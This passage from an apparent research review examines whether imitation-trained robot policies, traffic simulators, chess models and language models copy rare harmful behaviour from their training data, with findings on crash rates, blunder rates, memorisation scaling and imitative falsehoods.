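The difference in safety is very large, while the completion rates are almost the same. But besides excluding damage, the filtered set also included demonstrations by people who could see the health display and were probably more careful.

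For a separate task, moving a cup of water, Balaji and colleagues trained a fairly crude Gaussian policy on 25 safe and 25 unsafe demonstrations. The policy completed the task in every run, but 80% of its runs were unsafe, compared with 50% of the demonstrations.

Averaging may explain this. If safe demonstrators carried the cup around a laptop and unsafe ones carried it straight over, an intermediate path could still pass over the laptop. The Gaussian's random variation could also have caused spills that no demonstrator caused. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't test rare behaviour, because the unsafe behaviour appeared in half of the data.

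The Gaussian policy's 20% is not directly comparable with the flow policy's 35% on the countertop. The two policies performed different tasks with different data, and the share of damaging demonstrations is known only for the cup.

### Comparing types of policy

Other experiments compare policy types more directly, but they don't start with a known set of unsafe demonstrations. *Discrete Contrastive Learning for Diffusion Policies in Autonomous Driving* (2025) trained driving policies on recordings of real traffic and tested them in simulated versions of four roads. A diffusion policy crashed in 6.3% of runs and a policy trained with squared error in 6.5%. Each figure had an uncertainty of about 0.3 percentage points, so the two crash rates were indistinguishable.

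Crashes are very rare in ordinary traffic recordings, so imitation error probably caused most of the crashes here. The hypothesis predicts that a more expressive policy would reduce this kind of harm, but greater expressiveness made almost no difference. The result provides little evidence about copied harm, since the recordings contained few crashes to copy.

The policies that Fan and colleagues tested on LIBERO also differ in how they produce actions. π0 is a flow policy, while OpenVLA-OFT learns by regression and outputs one action sequence for each observation. π0 was safe in 77.5% of runs and OpenVLA-OFT in 80.1%. But OpenVLA-OFT also succeeded more often (97.8% against 93.9%), and the two models differ in size and earlier training, so expressiveness may not explain any of the difference in safety.

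*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) found larger differences in another set of simulated tasks. Of OpenVLA-OFT's successful runs, 12.5% were unsafe, compared with 25.0% for a large diffusion model called RDT, 29.4% for Diffusion Policy and 37.5% for an older model called ACT. Like OpenVLA-OFT, ACT normally gives a single action sequence for each observation, so the safest and least safe models were both of the less expressive kind, with the diffusion models in between. In these tests, models that were better at the tasks also tended to be safer.

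Expressive policies do not appear more dangerous overall in these comparisons. But the comparisons don't separate copied harm from imitation error, so they can't rule out an increase in copied harm.

### What a direct test would require

Nobody seems to have run the direct test, perhaps partly because labelled data is lacking. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that its researchers knew of no robot manipulation dataset with enough information to label individual moments reliably as safe or unsafe. They recorded 5,000 runs of their own in simulated scenes where collisions were likely, and 88.6% contained at least one safety violation. Using this dataset to study rare unsafe behaviour would require discarding most of the unsafe runs.

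*SafeCasa* (2026) is a more suitable starting point. Its simulated household data includes safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures. An engineer could combine 980 safe successes with 20 unsafe ones, train regression, Gaussian and flow policies with similar networks on this mixture, and measure how often each policy behaved unsafely. The deletion test would then show how much of the unsafe behaviour the policies had copied.

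The test would need far more runs than most robot experiments. If a policy behaves unsafely 2% of the time, 30 runs have a 55% chance of including no unsafe behaviour. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 1% rate with 80% reliability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 2,300 runs per policy. That is practical in a simulator but would be slow on a real robot.

The engineer would also have to control the context of the unsafe demonstrations. *SafeCasa* creates many of its collisions by placing an obstacle in the path of a recorded movement. If obstacles appeared only in the unsafe demonstrations, collisions would be rare overall but common in scenes with obstacles, and even a regression policy could learn them. The dataset also contains runs in which the robot avoids the obstacle, so the engineer could include enough of these to make collisions rare in those scenes too.

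## Do models of human drivers and chess players make human mistakes at the human rate?

Simulated drivers trained by imitation collide several times more often than the people they imitate, while a chess model can blunder at almost exactly the human rate. Researchers know roughly how often people make these mistakes because police record crashes and chess programs can grade every move in millions of online games. Crashes are so rare that a simulated driver's own errors outnumber any it could have copied. Chess blunders are common enough for a model to learn, but it makes too few of them if it always plays its most likely move or if its input doesn't include how much time the player has left.

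### A roundabout with a known crash rate

Engineers who test self-driving cars in simulation need the surrounding traffic to crash about as often as real traffic. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) built a simulator called NeuralNDE for a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Real drivers there crash 1.21 times per 10,000 km, nearly 200 times the average the paper cites for human drivers. But if each car travels about 100 m through the roundabout, that is only one crash in about 80,000 crossings.

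NeuralNDE's main network learns from vehicle movements recorded by roadside sensors. Every 0.4 seconds, it takes the recent movements of up to 32 vehicles, predicts a bell curve of their possible next actions, and samples from it. Yan and colleagues trained it partly by imitation and partly like the generator in a GAN.

On its own, this network matched normal driving but crashed far too often. Yan and colleagues attribute the crashes to the shortage of dangerous situations in the training data. The recordings contained plenty of ordinary driving but few examples of drivers getting out of trouble, much like the expert laps that left the video-game kart unable to recover. They therefore added a correction to each step of the simulation:

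1. The main network proposes movements for all the vehicles.
2. A module called the conflict critic checks them for possible collisions.
3. If it finds one, it lets the dangerous movement go ahead with a certain probability.
4. Otherwise, a second network, trained on physics and driving rules, changes the movements to avoid the collision.

Yan and colleagues chose the probability in step 3 to fit the roundabout's real crash statistics, including the mix of crash types in police reports from 2016 to 2020. In about 15,000 simulated hours, vehicles in NeuralNDE crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 km, almost exactly the real rate.

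This match comes from calibration, not from what the network learned from the recordings. Suppose the uncorrected network would crash 50 times per 10,000 km and the correction always works. Letting 2.4% of the conflicts through uncorrected gives 1.2 crashes, letting 10% through gives five, and letting none through gives zero. The engineer can produce any crash rate below the uncorrected one, so the final rate doesn't measure how well the network imitates dangerous driving.

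NeuralNDE also reproduced the severity of crashes and the distances between vehicles in near misses. These results may be better evidence of what it learned, since Yan and colleagues name only the crash rate and crash types as examples of what they calibrated. But the correction also affects near misses.

Imitation errors can lower the crash rate as well as raise it. Yan and colleagues give the example of simulated cars that keep a different distance from each other than real cars do at the roundabout's entrance, which could make crashes too rare and a self-driving car look safer than it is. But they report that earlier simulators based on imitation have tended to produce too many crashes.

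### Collisions in Waymo's recordings and in simulation

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a benchmark that scores how closely simulated road users match real ones that Waymo's vehicles recorded. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran several simulators on the same nine-second scenes and counted collisions among all moving road users.

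| Source of the movements | Road users that collide | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 0.56% | 5.2% |
| GUMP (imitation) | 4.06% | 36.3% |
| SMART (imitation) | 3.13% | 15.1% |
| CAT-K (imitation, then training on its own simulated runs) | 3.41% | 15.7% |
| R1Sim (imitation, then reinforcement learning) | 3.36% | 15.5% |
| CAT-K with Wang and colleagues' correction | 2.46% | 10.8% |

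Even the recorded rate is implausibly high, because people do not crash in 5% of nine-second scenes. Most of the recorded collisions are probably measurement errors in which two outlines overlap slightly. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a similar case, in which noise made a recorded vehicle appear to hit the edge of the road. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) compares its own agents with top entries to the benchmark on the assumption that human drivers have almost no collisions.

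The recorded collision rate still puts a ceiling on how many of SMART's collisions copying could explain. If SMART copied the recorded collisions at the rate in the data, copying would account for 0.56 percentage points of its 3.13% collision rate. The rest, more than four fifths of its collisions, would come from imitation error.

Wang and colleagues trace some of these errors to missing context. If a driver brakes for an obstacle that another vehicle hides from Waymo's sensors, the recording shows a sudden stop with no visible cause, and a model trained on it may learn to stop for no reason. Braking was sensible for the driver but is dangerous when the model repeats it on a clear road. Errors also build up during a run, as the worst-case theory of imitation would suggest, and CAT-K behaved abnormally more often as its simulations went on.

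Better imitation seems to reduce such errors. GUMP reproduced the distances between road users much less accurately than SMART and had collisions in more than twice as many scenes. On Waymo's benchmark, *AutoWorld* (2026) had the highest realism score among simulators trained only by imitation. On nuPlan, another collection of recorded traffic, its collision rate was 8.14%, compared with 23.91% for the next-best method.

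Beyond some point, however, the benchmark's measure of fidelity conflicts with safety. Wang and colleagues ran a simulator many times from the same starting scenes, used rules to label collisions and traffic violations, and trained an evaluator on the results. During simulation, the evaluator lowers the probability of actions likely to end badly. The correction cut the share of scenes with a collision by 31% but lowered the realism score from 0.76 to 0.72. Wang and colleagues argue that the score favours similarity to recordings even where the recordings leave out the reason for a driver's behaviour.

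In one scene in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, the recorded path included a collision. A policy fine-tuned with reinforcement learning avoided the collision in every run but scored much lower than the policy trained only by imitation. Choosing models by this score would favour those that copy harmful behaviour, at least in scenes like this one.

### Chess models trained on human games

A chess model gives a probability to every legal move, so it cannot average a good move and a bad one into something in between. Programs such as Stockfish, which play far better than any person, can grade the move the model chooses. Players have ratings, so researchers can compare a model with people of a particular skill level.

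*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first model in the Maia series, which predicts the chess moves people will play. It has the kind of network that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, uses to suggest moves, and was trained on games from the website Lichess. The researchers trained nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, and each was most accurate for players near its own band.

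They also found that a weakened chess program did not make human mistakes. When they limited how far ahead Stockfish could look, the stronger versions generally predicted people's moves better than the weaker ones, even for weak players. A program can therefore play badly without making the mistakes people make, so matching the human error rate is not enough to show that a model has copied human errors.

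*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine versions of Maia with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. On average, its most likely move matched the person's move in 53.3% of positions, compared with 51.4% for the best single version of Maia. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which treats each square of the board as a separate input. Maia-3 matched the person's move in 57.1% of positions, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 on the same positions. *Otter* (Kumar, 2026) added the last 20 moves and the remaining time on the clock as inputs, and reported 55.2% on a different set of positions.

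Models of human chess players predict bad moves less accurately than good ones. Tang and colleagues define a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. All the models they compared became less accurate as the human move got worse, although Maia-2 did better than the original Maia across most of the range. Monroe and colleagues break their results down by rating instead of move quality. Kumar writes that blunders are "systematically underpredicted" by Otter and all earlier models of human chess, but gives no figures.

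### The most likely move and the probability of a blunder

A model can have low accuracy on blunders and still give them the right probability. Suppose in 90% of positions, nine players in ten find a sound move and one in ten makes a particular blunder. The other 10% of positions are traps, where 60% of players blunder. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly can either sample from them or always play its most likely move.

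| Who chooses the move | Blunders in ordinary positions | Blunders in traps | Blunders overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| Perfect model, sampling | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| Perfect model, most likely move | 0% | 100% | 10% |

The perfect model's most likely move would match the human move 95% of the time when the person played well, but only 40% of the time when the person blundered. Always playing the most likely move removes mistakes that are rare in their context and exaggerates those that are common, as averaging did for the cart. Where most mistakes are rare in their context, this can make the model stronger than the people it learned from.

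Kumar's explanation is that blunders are infrequent and so receive little weight in the loss. This is a good reason to expect a model to learn them slowly, but the loss is still lowest when the model gives each move its true probability, so infrequency alone doesn't make a fully trained model underestimate blunders. His claim is convincing for the single most likely move, but we need a different kind of evidence to judge whether it holds for the probabilities.

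Tang and colleagues compared the probabilities that Maia-2 and the 1900-rated version of Maia assigned to the moves people actually played. Maia-2 usually assigned these moves more probability, and the difference was larger for blunders than for the best moves. This fits the hypothesis, since the more accurate imitator gave more weight to human mistakes. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the older model was trained only on players rated around 1900 and had no input indicating when a player was weaker. The comparison also doesn't show how often either model would blunder if it sampled its moves.

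### Blunders when time is short

The best measurement of that rate comes from Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*. They trained two networks with Maia-3's design and about 23 million parameters each. One received the time control, the players' remaining time and the pace of recent moves, while the other received zeros instead. Dziwniel and Lu then sampled moves from each network's unaltered probabilities and graded the moves with Stockfish.

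Time pressure makes people play much worse. Compared with Stockfish's choice, players lost an average of 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) per move when they had more than half their time left, and 136 when they had less than 5% left. The table gives the blunder rates for positions with less than 5% left.

| Who chooses the move | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| People | 11.6% |
| Model that sees the clock | 11.4% |
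| Model that doesn't see the clock | 9.5% |
| Model that sees the clock, given a false reading of ample time | 9.0% |

The first model came within 0.2 percentage points of the human blunder rate by imitation alone, without the calibration used for NeuralNDE. It also predicted moves in these positions more accurately than the second model (59.1% against 56.6%), so here the more faithful imitator made more of the harmful choices, as the hypothesis predicts.

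When players had plenty of time, the model without a clock instead played worse than they did, because it had learned one average policy for relaxed and hurried play. Giving it the clock would raise its blunder rate when time is short and lower it when time is plentiful. The two models were equally expressive and almost the same size, so the difference came from whether a model's input identified the situations in which blunders are common. The cart's input was incomplete in the same way when its camera missed the lorry.

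These results come from one full training run of each model, and a matching blunder rate doesn't prove that the model makes the same blunders as people. The models also chose single moves in positions that people had reached, so their errors could not build up over a game as they do in simulated traffic. And a mistake that occurs in more than one move in ten is not very rare. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for rarer mistakes, such as the one move in several thousand where a strong player gives away a queen.

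Many chess models have had little chance to learn mistakes made in a hurry. Monroe and colleagues removed every position after a player's time first fell below 30 seconds, and the earlier Maia models used similar filters. These filters were meant to remove noise, but they also remove the part of the game in which people blunder most. A larger version of Dziwniel and Lu's model was 4.9 percentage points more accurate than Maia-3 in severe time trouble. Most of that lead disappeared when they replaced each position's clock readings with those from another position.

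A larger network may not help much with weak players' mistakes. Monroe and colleagues trained versions of Maia-3 with 5, 23 and 79 million parameters, and the extra size improved predictions of strong play several times more than predictions of weak play. They suggest that weak players are inconsistent, which limits how accurately their moves can be predicted. But a model can still learn the right rates of mistakes from inconsistent players, just as it can learn that a fair coin lands heads half the time without being able to predict each toss.

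### What Maia-2 encodes when it blunders

A chess model that blunders may have failed to detect a threat, which would be an imitation error that happens to look human. Or it may have learned that players of a certain rating often ignore that threat, which would be a copied mistake. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations on more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered at its lowest rating setting but chose the best move at higher ones.

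Simple classifiers called linear probes were trained to detect 172 chess concepts from the network's internal activity, such as whether a particular piece was under threat. They were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting. The information about the threat was therefore still present when the model played as a weak player and did not respond to it.

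Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which converts this internal activity into moves, training a separate version for each concept. At the lowest ratings, the model went from choosing the best move in 14.4% of positions to choosing it in 82.8%. This share reached 80.0% even when they trained the final layer only on activity from the highest rating setting. Amplifying internal features associated with the relevant concept, without retraining, raised it to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for randomly chosen features.

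This is good evidence that Maia-2 copied many of these blunders rather than making them for lack of information. But the 172 concepts describe the current position, not plans several moves deep. Tang and colleagues also probed for a broader judgement, Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, and found that Maia-2's internal activity reflected it less accurately at lower ratings, so some of its weaker play may come from assessing positions less well.

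The result also means that a high rate of copied mistakes is not a sign of a weak model, since Maia-2 can produce the better move after a small change to its final layer or when given a higher rating as input. A model that plays well at one setting may still have learned mistakes that it makes at another.

### When imitators make too many mistakes or too few

A simple formula helps explain why the simulated drivers and the chess model gave such different results. If people make a mistake at rate *h*, the model copies a share *k* of those mistakes, and its own imitation errors add further mistakes at rate *e*, then

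model's rate = *k* × *h* + *e*

The model makes mistakes more often than people do if *e* is greater than (1 − *k*) × *h*, and less often if *e* is smaller. Suppose *e* is 0.1%. If people crash in 0.01% of runs, the model will crash at least ten times as often as they do, even if it copies none of their crashes. If people blunder on 10% of moves and the model copies four fifths of those blunders, it will blunder on only 8.1% of moves.

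Imitators are therefore likely to overproduce a harm that, like a collision, is very rare in the data and can result from small errors that build up over many steps. Imitators are likely to underproduce a harm that is more common than their own errors if their inputs leave out what triggers it, if someone has filtered out the situations where it occurs, or if they always take the most likely action.

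Falling collision rates in traffic simulation are consistent with the hypothesis but don't confirm it, because total harm can fall while copied harm rises, as happened with the cart. To confirm it, researchers would have to identify which of the remaining crashes the model had copied.

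## Why do larger language models learn rarer patterns?

Larger language models learn patterns that are too rare for smaller ones, largely because common patterns take up most of a small model's capacity. Experiments with invented tasks, made-up biographies and repeated passages support this explanation. However, these experiments used harmless material, and the clearest ones tested patterns that are rare overall but predictable in context.

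### Capacity rather than expressiveness

Pretraining is behaviour cloning on text. For every context, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.

Even a small language model can divide its probability among several very different continuations, so it doesn't have to average them as a regression policy does. The smallest model discussed below can't represent every possible distribution, because it computes scores for about 50,000 tokens from only 64 numbers, but it isn't restricted to a single mode.

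The comparison with robot policies is therefore inexact. Enlarging a language model changes its capacity, which determines how many patterns it can store and how many contexts it can tell apart, whereas replacing a regression policy with a flow policy changes the policy's expressiveness.

Suppose a word follows a particular phrase 80% of the time and never appears anywhere else, and the phrase makes up one in 1,000 contexts. A model that can't recognise the phrase does best by giving the word a probability of 0.08% everywhere. It then produces the word at the right overall rate, but almost always in the wrong place. It almost never produces longer patterns, because the probabilities of their tokens multiply. A model that gives each of ten tokens in a row a probability of 0.9 produces the whole sequence 35% of the time, compared with 0.1% of the time if it gives each token a probability of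 0.5.

### Why more data may not be enough

A small model might simply need more training. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that this won't always help. They start from a standard formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

loss = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*L*₀ is the loss that no model can remove, and more data shrinks only the last term. With α at about 0.46, an earlier estimate that Huang and colleagues use, a model a tenth of the size has a middle term 2.9 times as large, however much data it gets. A larger model with limited data can therefore reach a loss that a smaller one would never reach. They acknowledge that the formula may fail for unlimited data. It also doesn't show which patterns the smaller model would miss.

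### Which features a small network keeps

To find out, they trained small networks on a mixture of up to 32 artificial tasks. A task's frequency is its share of the training examples, and its features are the aspects of the input that determine the answer. No two tasks share a feature. A feature's strength is the squared error on its task if the network ignores that feature.

All the tasks share one layer, which can carry *N* features, and *N* is called the network's width. Each task then has its own output layer. The total loss is

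sum over tasks of frequency × (total strength of the features left out)

Leaving out a feature therefore increases the loss by its task's frequency times its strength. Huang and colleagues call this product the feature's utility and prove that the best network of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the highest utility.

Suppose two tasks have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, and each has features with strengths of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The common task's utilities are 0.9, 0.45, 0.225, 0.1125 and 0.056, while the rare task's are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. The table shows which feature the network adds with each extra unit of width, and how much of each task's total strength it has captured by that point.

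| Width | Feature added | Utility | Common task captured | Rare task captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common, first | 0.9 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | Common, second | 0.45 | 75% | 0% |
| 3 | Common, third | 0.225 | 88% | 0% |
| 4 | Common, fourth | 0.1125 | 94% | 0% |
| 5 | Rare, first | 0.1 | 94% | 50% |
| 6 | Common, fifth | 0.056 | 97% | 50% |
| 7 | Rare, second | 0.05 | 97% | 75% |

At width 4, the network has removed 84% of the total loss but has learned nothing about the rare task. A network of width 1 trained only on the rare task would capture half of that task. The width-4 network could therefore represent the rare task's main feature, but using its capacity for other tasks reduces the total loss more.

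The width needed for a rarer task depends on how quickly strength falls from one feature of the common task to the next. If the rare task makes up one in 10,000 examples and strengths still halve with each feature, the network needs a width of 15 to keep the rare task's first feature. If strengths instead fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it needs a width of 100. A common task with many moderately useful details can therefore keep the network from learning a rare one until the network is much wider.

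Trained networks closely followed the predicted order. When Huang and colleagues trained six of them for a million steps instead of 100,000, the networks still did about as badly on the tasks that hadn't fitted as if they had always guessed the average answer. When they varied the strengths as well as the frequencies, a rare task's feature sometimes came before weaker features of more common tasks, as the rule predicts. Frequency alone therefore doesn't determine what a small model misses.

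### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The rule describes the best possible network, but training also has to find that network from examples that seldom appear. Huang and colleagues show that the upper limit on the common tasks' combined pull on the shared layer falls as the network captures more of those tasks. A small network leaves much of the common tasks' signal unexplained, so training on them keeps changing the units that a rare example has just adjusted.

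Their simplest case has one unit and two tasks. The unit points in some direction, and an angle of zero means that it serves only the common task. A rare example increases the angle slightly and each common example reduces it. If *G* common examples follow the rare one, the fraction of the angle that remains is about

e^(−2η*G*)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With η at 0.01, 82% remains after 10 common examples, 14% after 100 and practically nothing after 1,000. The next rare example then has to start again. With two units, one can specialise in each task, and the rare task's unit stays in place.

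A larger network has room for rare features after it has learned most of the common ones. A rare feature can permanently displace a common one only if it has higher utility than the weakest common feature in the network. In the example above, the rare task's feature has a utility of 0.1. It can't displace the weakest common feature at width 4, which has a utility of 0.1125, but it can at width 5, where the weakest has a utility of 0.056.

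To test this account, Huang and colleagues varied the gap between rare examples without changing their total number. They withheld the rare task for *G* steps, then put all the missed examples into one batch. In one version, the task made up about 0.06% of the data and each batch held 512 examples, so after a gap of 1,280 steps, a single batch would contain roughly 400 examples of the task.

Longer gaps between rare examples reduced performance on the rare task in networks of every width, but much more in narrow ones. Narrow networks learned the task briefly from each batch and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wider networks retained enough to improve with each batch. Performance on common tasks hardly changed. Since the total number of rare examples was the same throughout, the difference must come from how much the networks retained between those examples.

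### Two invented tasks in real pretraining

Huang and colleagues then pretrained language models with about 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. The models used the design of OLMo, an open family of language models, and most of the text came from OLMo's training data.

Into this text they inserted two tasks that almost certainly didn't occur in it already. They picked 100 random tokens and secretly assigned each a number from 0 to 99. Every example consisted of two of these tokens and an answer:

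- In the comparison task, the answer was one of two other tokens, depending on whether the first number was smaller than the second.
- In the addition task, the answer was the token for the sum of the two numbers, with 100 subtracted if the sum reached 100.

Each task had 10,000 possible pairs. Half appeared in training and half were kept for testing, so a model that only memorised the training pairs would do badly on the test. The frequency of examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

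Larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models did, and they did better on both training and unseen pairs. On the addition task, only the larger models trained at higher frequencies went from memorising pairs to working out unseen sums, so size did not make up for a very low frequency.

The effect of size depended on how rare the comparison task was. Huang and colleagues plotted each model's loss on the task against its loss on ordinary web text. With 10 to 100 examples of the task per batch, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve. Larger models got further along it with the same data, but smaller ones seemed to learn in the same way. With one example per batch, the smaller models left the curve one after another, and their loss on the task levelled off while their loss on web text kept falling.

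One example per batch is rare, because a batch contained about 4 million tokens. At that frequency, the whole run included about 50,000 examples, and each training pair appeared about ten times. At the lowest frequency, each pair appeared about once.

The language models also showed signs of the same overwriting. When examples arrived together after a longer gap, the models' loss on the task was higher, even though the overall frequency was unchanged. Huang and colleagues also measured how far ordinary text pushed the units most involved in the comparison task along the direction that mattered for that task. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the average was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with large swings between batches, and 0.00008 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Ordinary text therefore interfered with the task in the small model but hardly at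 all in the large one.

These experiments don't rule out other reasons why size helps. Huang and colleagues say that larger models also learn more from each example and can represent more. They did not test extreme frequencies or models with more than 4 billion parameters.

### A threshold for learning facts

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) found that a small increase in model size can take models from learning almost no rare facts to learning most of them. The researchers wrote biographies of hundreds of thousands of invented people, each giving a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. They mixed these with web text and tested whether models trained on the mixture could complete each fact exactly.

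When biographies made up 20% of the data, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of them, even after about 3,000 exposures to each person. A 410-million-parameter model trained on biographies of more people learned almost none when biographies made up 30% of the data, but it learned 80% of the facts when biographies made up 40%.

The biographies made up 20% of the training data, but they were divided among 320,000 people, so each one was rare, accounting for less than one token in a million. Gu and colleagues compare a language model to someone packing a knapsack, because it stores whatever reduces the loss most for the space it takes. The biographies were all equally common and similarly complex, which may explain why they became worth storing at about the same model size. We expect a more gradual change with a more varied collection of facts.

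The same reasoning suggests repetition can substitute for size. Gu and colleagues got models to learn more biographies by training them on only a random subset of the people, so each person appeared more often. A false claim repeated on many web pages should also be easier to learn than many different claims that each appear once.

Failing to learn a fact can also cause harm. A model that hasn't stored someone's birthplace may still name a plausible city when asked. If that city is wrong, the harm would come from imitation error, which more capacity should reduce.

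### How verbatim memorisation grows with size

Researchers have more data on memorised passages than on rare tasks. They usually test memorisation by giving a model a short extract from its training data and checking whether its most likely continuation matches the original word for word.

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues applied this test to Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. They used 32 tokens as the prompt and required the next 32 to match. The table compares the smaller models with the 12-billion-parameter model.

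| Model | Its memorised passages that the 12B model also memorised | The 12B model's memorised passages that it also memorised |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 410M | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.4B | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9B | 88.4% | 79.5% |

The largest model had roughly 170 times as many parameters as the smallest. It memorised nearly everything the smallest had, and an estimated five times as many passages in total. An engineer therefore can't assume that a large model won't memorise a passage just because a small trial model failed to repeat it.

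Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, tested 20 models from six families and also found that the memorisation rate rose steadily with size within each family. The table gives three examples. The families have different training data, so the counts are comparable only within a row.

| Family | Sizes | Increase in parameters | Passages memorised | Increase in passages |
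|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160M to 12B | 75 times | 2,278 to 10,647 | 4.7 times |
| OLMo2 | 1B to 32B | 32 times | 39,219 to 96,284 | 2.5 times |
| StarCoder (code) | 1B to 7B | 7 times | 426,831 to 524,708 | 1.2 times |

Larger models also memorised passages with less common tokens, which fits the idea that they can learn patterns that appear less often. But a passage of uncommon tokens can still appear many times in the training data. Memorisation rates were also up to 100 times higher in one model family than another, so training data can matter more than size.

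Total storage grows faster than these counts. According to *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), the number of bits a model can memorise is proportional to its parameter count. Larger models may use much of the extra capacity for general patterns rather than exact passages. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found some evidence for this. Once a dataset exceeded a model's capacity, adding more data eventually led the model to replace details of individual examples with patterns that generalise.

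### Controlled tests of memorisation

Comparisons of existing models can't easily separate repetition from other reasons why a passage is easy to memorise. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) addressed this by inserting book extracts, biographies and test questions into web text and randomly choosing how many times each appeared, from zero to 256. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

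The larger model memorised more from the same number of copies, and its memorisation became measurable with fewer copies. Training on five times as much text weakened memorisation of the same inserted passages. Memorisation therefore depends less on the total number of copies than on their share of the training text, as with Huang and colleagues' tasks.

Memorisation also depended on when the passages appeared in training. Wei and colleagues found that the final 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten passages inserted only during the first quarter. It memorised more when they inserted the passages only in the last quarter than when they spread the copies throughout. We would expect both results if later text overwrites rare material.

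The experiment also shows that a test for exact repetition can miss learning. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a measurably lower loss on Wikipedia passages copied four times than on passages it hadn't seen, but exact repetition became detectable only at 16 copies. A rare pattern can therefore change a model's probabilities well before it appears often enough for the model to recite it.

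Counting every exact repetition as memorisation can also overstate how much a model has memorised. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) give the example of a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", which it may do simply because the name is a common placeholder. They compared the probability of each continuation after its original prompt with its average probability after thousands of unrelated extracts. They counted continuations that were likely after many of these extracts as common text rather than memorised passages.

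Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that count as memorised under the usual test were common text in this sense. Larger models memorised more passages even by the stricter test, but those passages were generally a smaller share of what the models could repeat. Verbatim counts are therefore weak evidence that larger models store rare passages, though the controlled insertions by Wei and colleagues also support that conclusion.

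### From harmless tasks to harmful behaviour

The invented tasks were harmless arithmetic on arbitrary tokens, so applying the results to harmful behaviour is an inference. It is a reasonable one because the training loss depends on how common and predictable a pattern is, not on whether it is harmful. A larger model should therefore have more capacity to learn rare harmful patterns as well as rare useful ones.

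But the tasks and biographies were rare only as a share of all the training data. Whenever one of the chosen pairs or a person's name appeared, the same answer followed. This resembles a cart that enters the walkway every time a lorry blocks its path. A model needs capacity to recognise such a situation and store the response.

Behaviour that is rare in its context is a different case. If one polite question in 100 receives a rude reply, even a small model may recognise polite questions and learn that rudeness occasionally follows. Extra capacity would help it write a convincing rude reply, but might hardly change how often it starts one. The experiments above didn't test this, because they measured whether models had learned the right answer rather than how often they produced an unusual one.

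Harmful text also shares much with ordinary text. An insult or a false claim uses familiar words and grammar, most of which a model learns from harmless writing. Huang and colleagues' theory, by contrast, assumes that tasks share no features, and their language models had to learn an arbitrary number for each token. A small model might therefore learn a harmful pattern at a frequency too low for it to learn the invented arithmetic, so the thresholds in these experiments can't be used to predict which harmful patterns a model of a given size will miss.

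## Do larger language models reproduce more of the harmful text they were trained on?

Larger language models reproduce some kinds of harmful text more often than smaller ones, but the best examples are patterns common in their context, such as popular misconceptions. When harmful material is very rare, larger models sometimes learn it faster, although the number of harmful training examples can matter more than model size. Nobody seems to have measured whether larger models come closer to the true rate of a harm that is rare in its context.

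A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow one insult with another. Developers usually train it further on helpful conversations and on judgements of its answers. After this post-training, the model may still be able to write abuse but seldom do so unprompted. The hypothesis is about how often a model produces harmful text, so a larger model's greater skill at writing such text on request is not evidence for it.

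### Popular misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. They distinguish two causes of false answers from models. GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, instead of 152,643, because it had not learned multiplication well enough. A model may also claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck because its training text makes that answer likely. Lin and colleagues call false answers of this second kind imitative falsehoods, and they expected larger models to produce more of them.

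Larger models were generally less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The most truthful model tested was the largest GPT-3, given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

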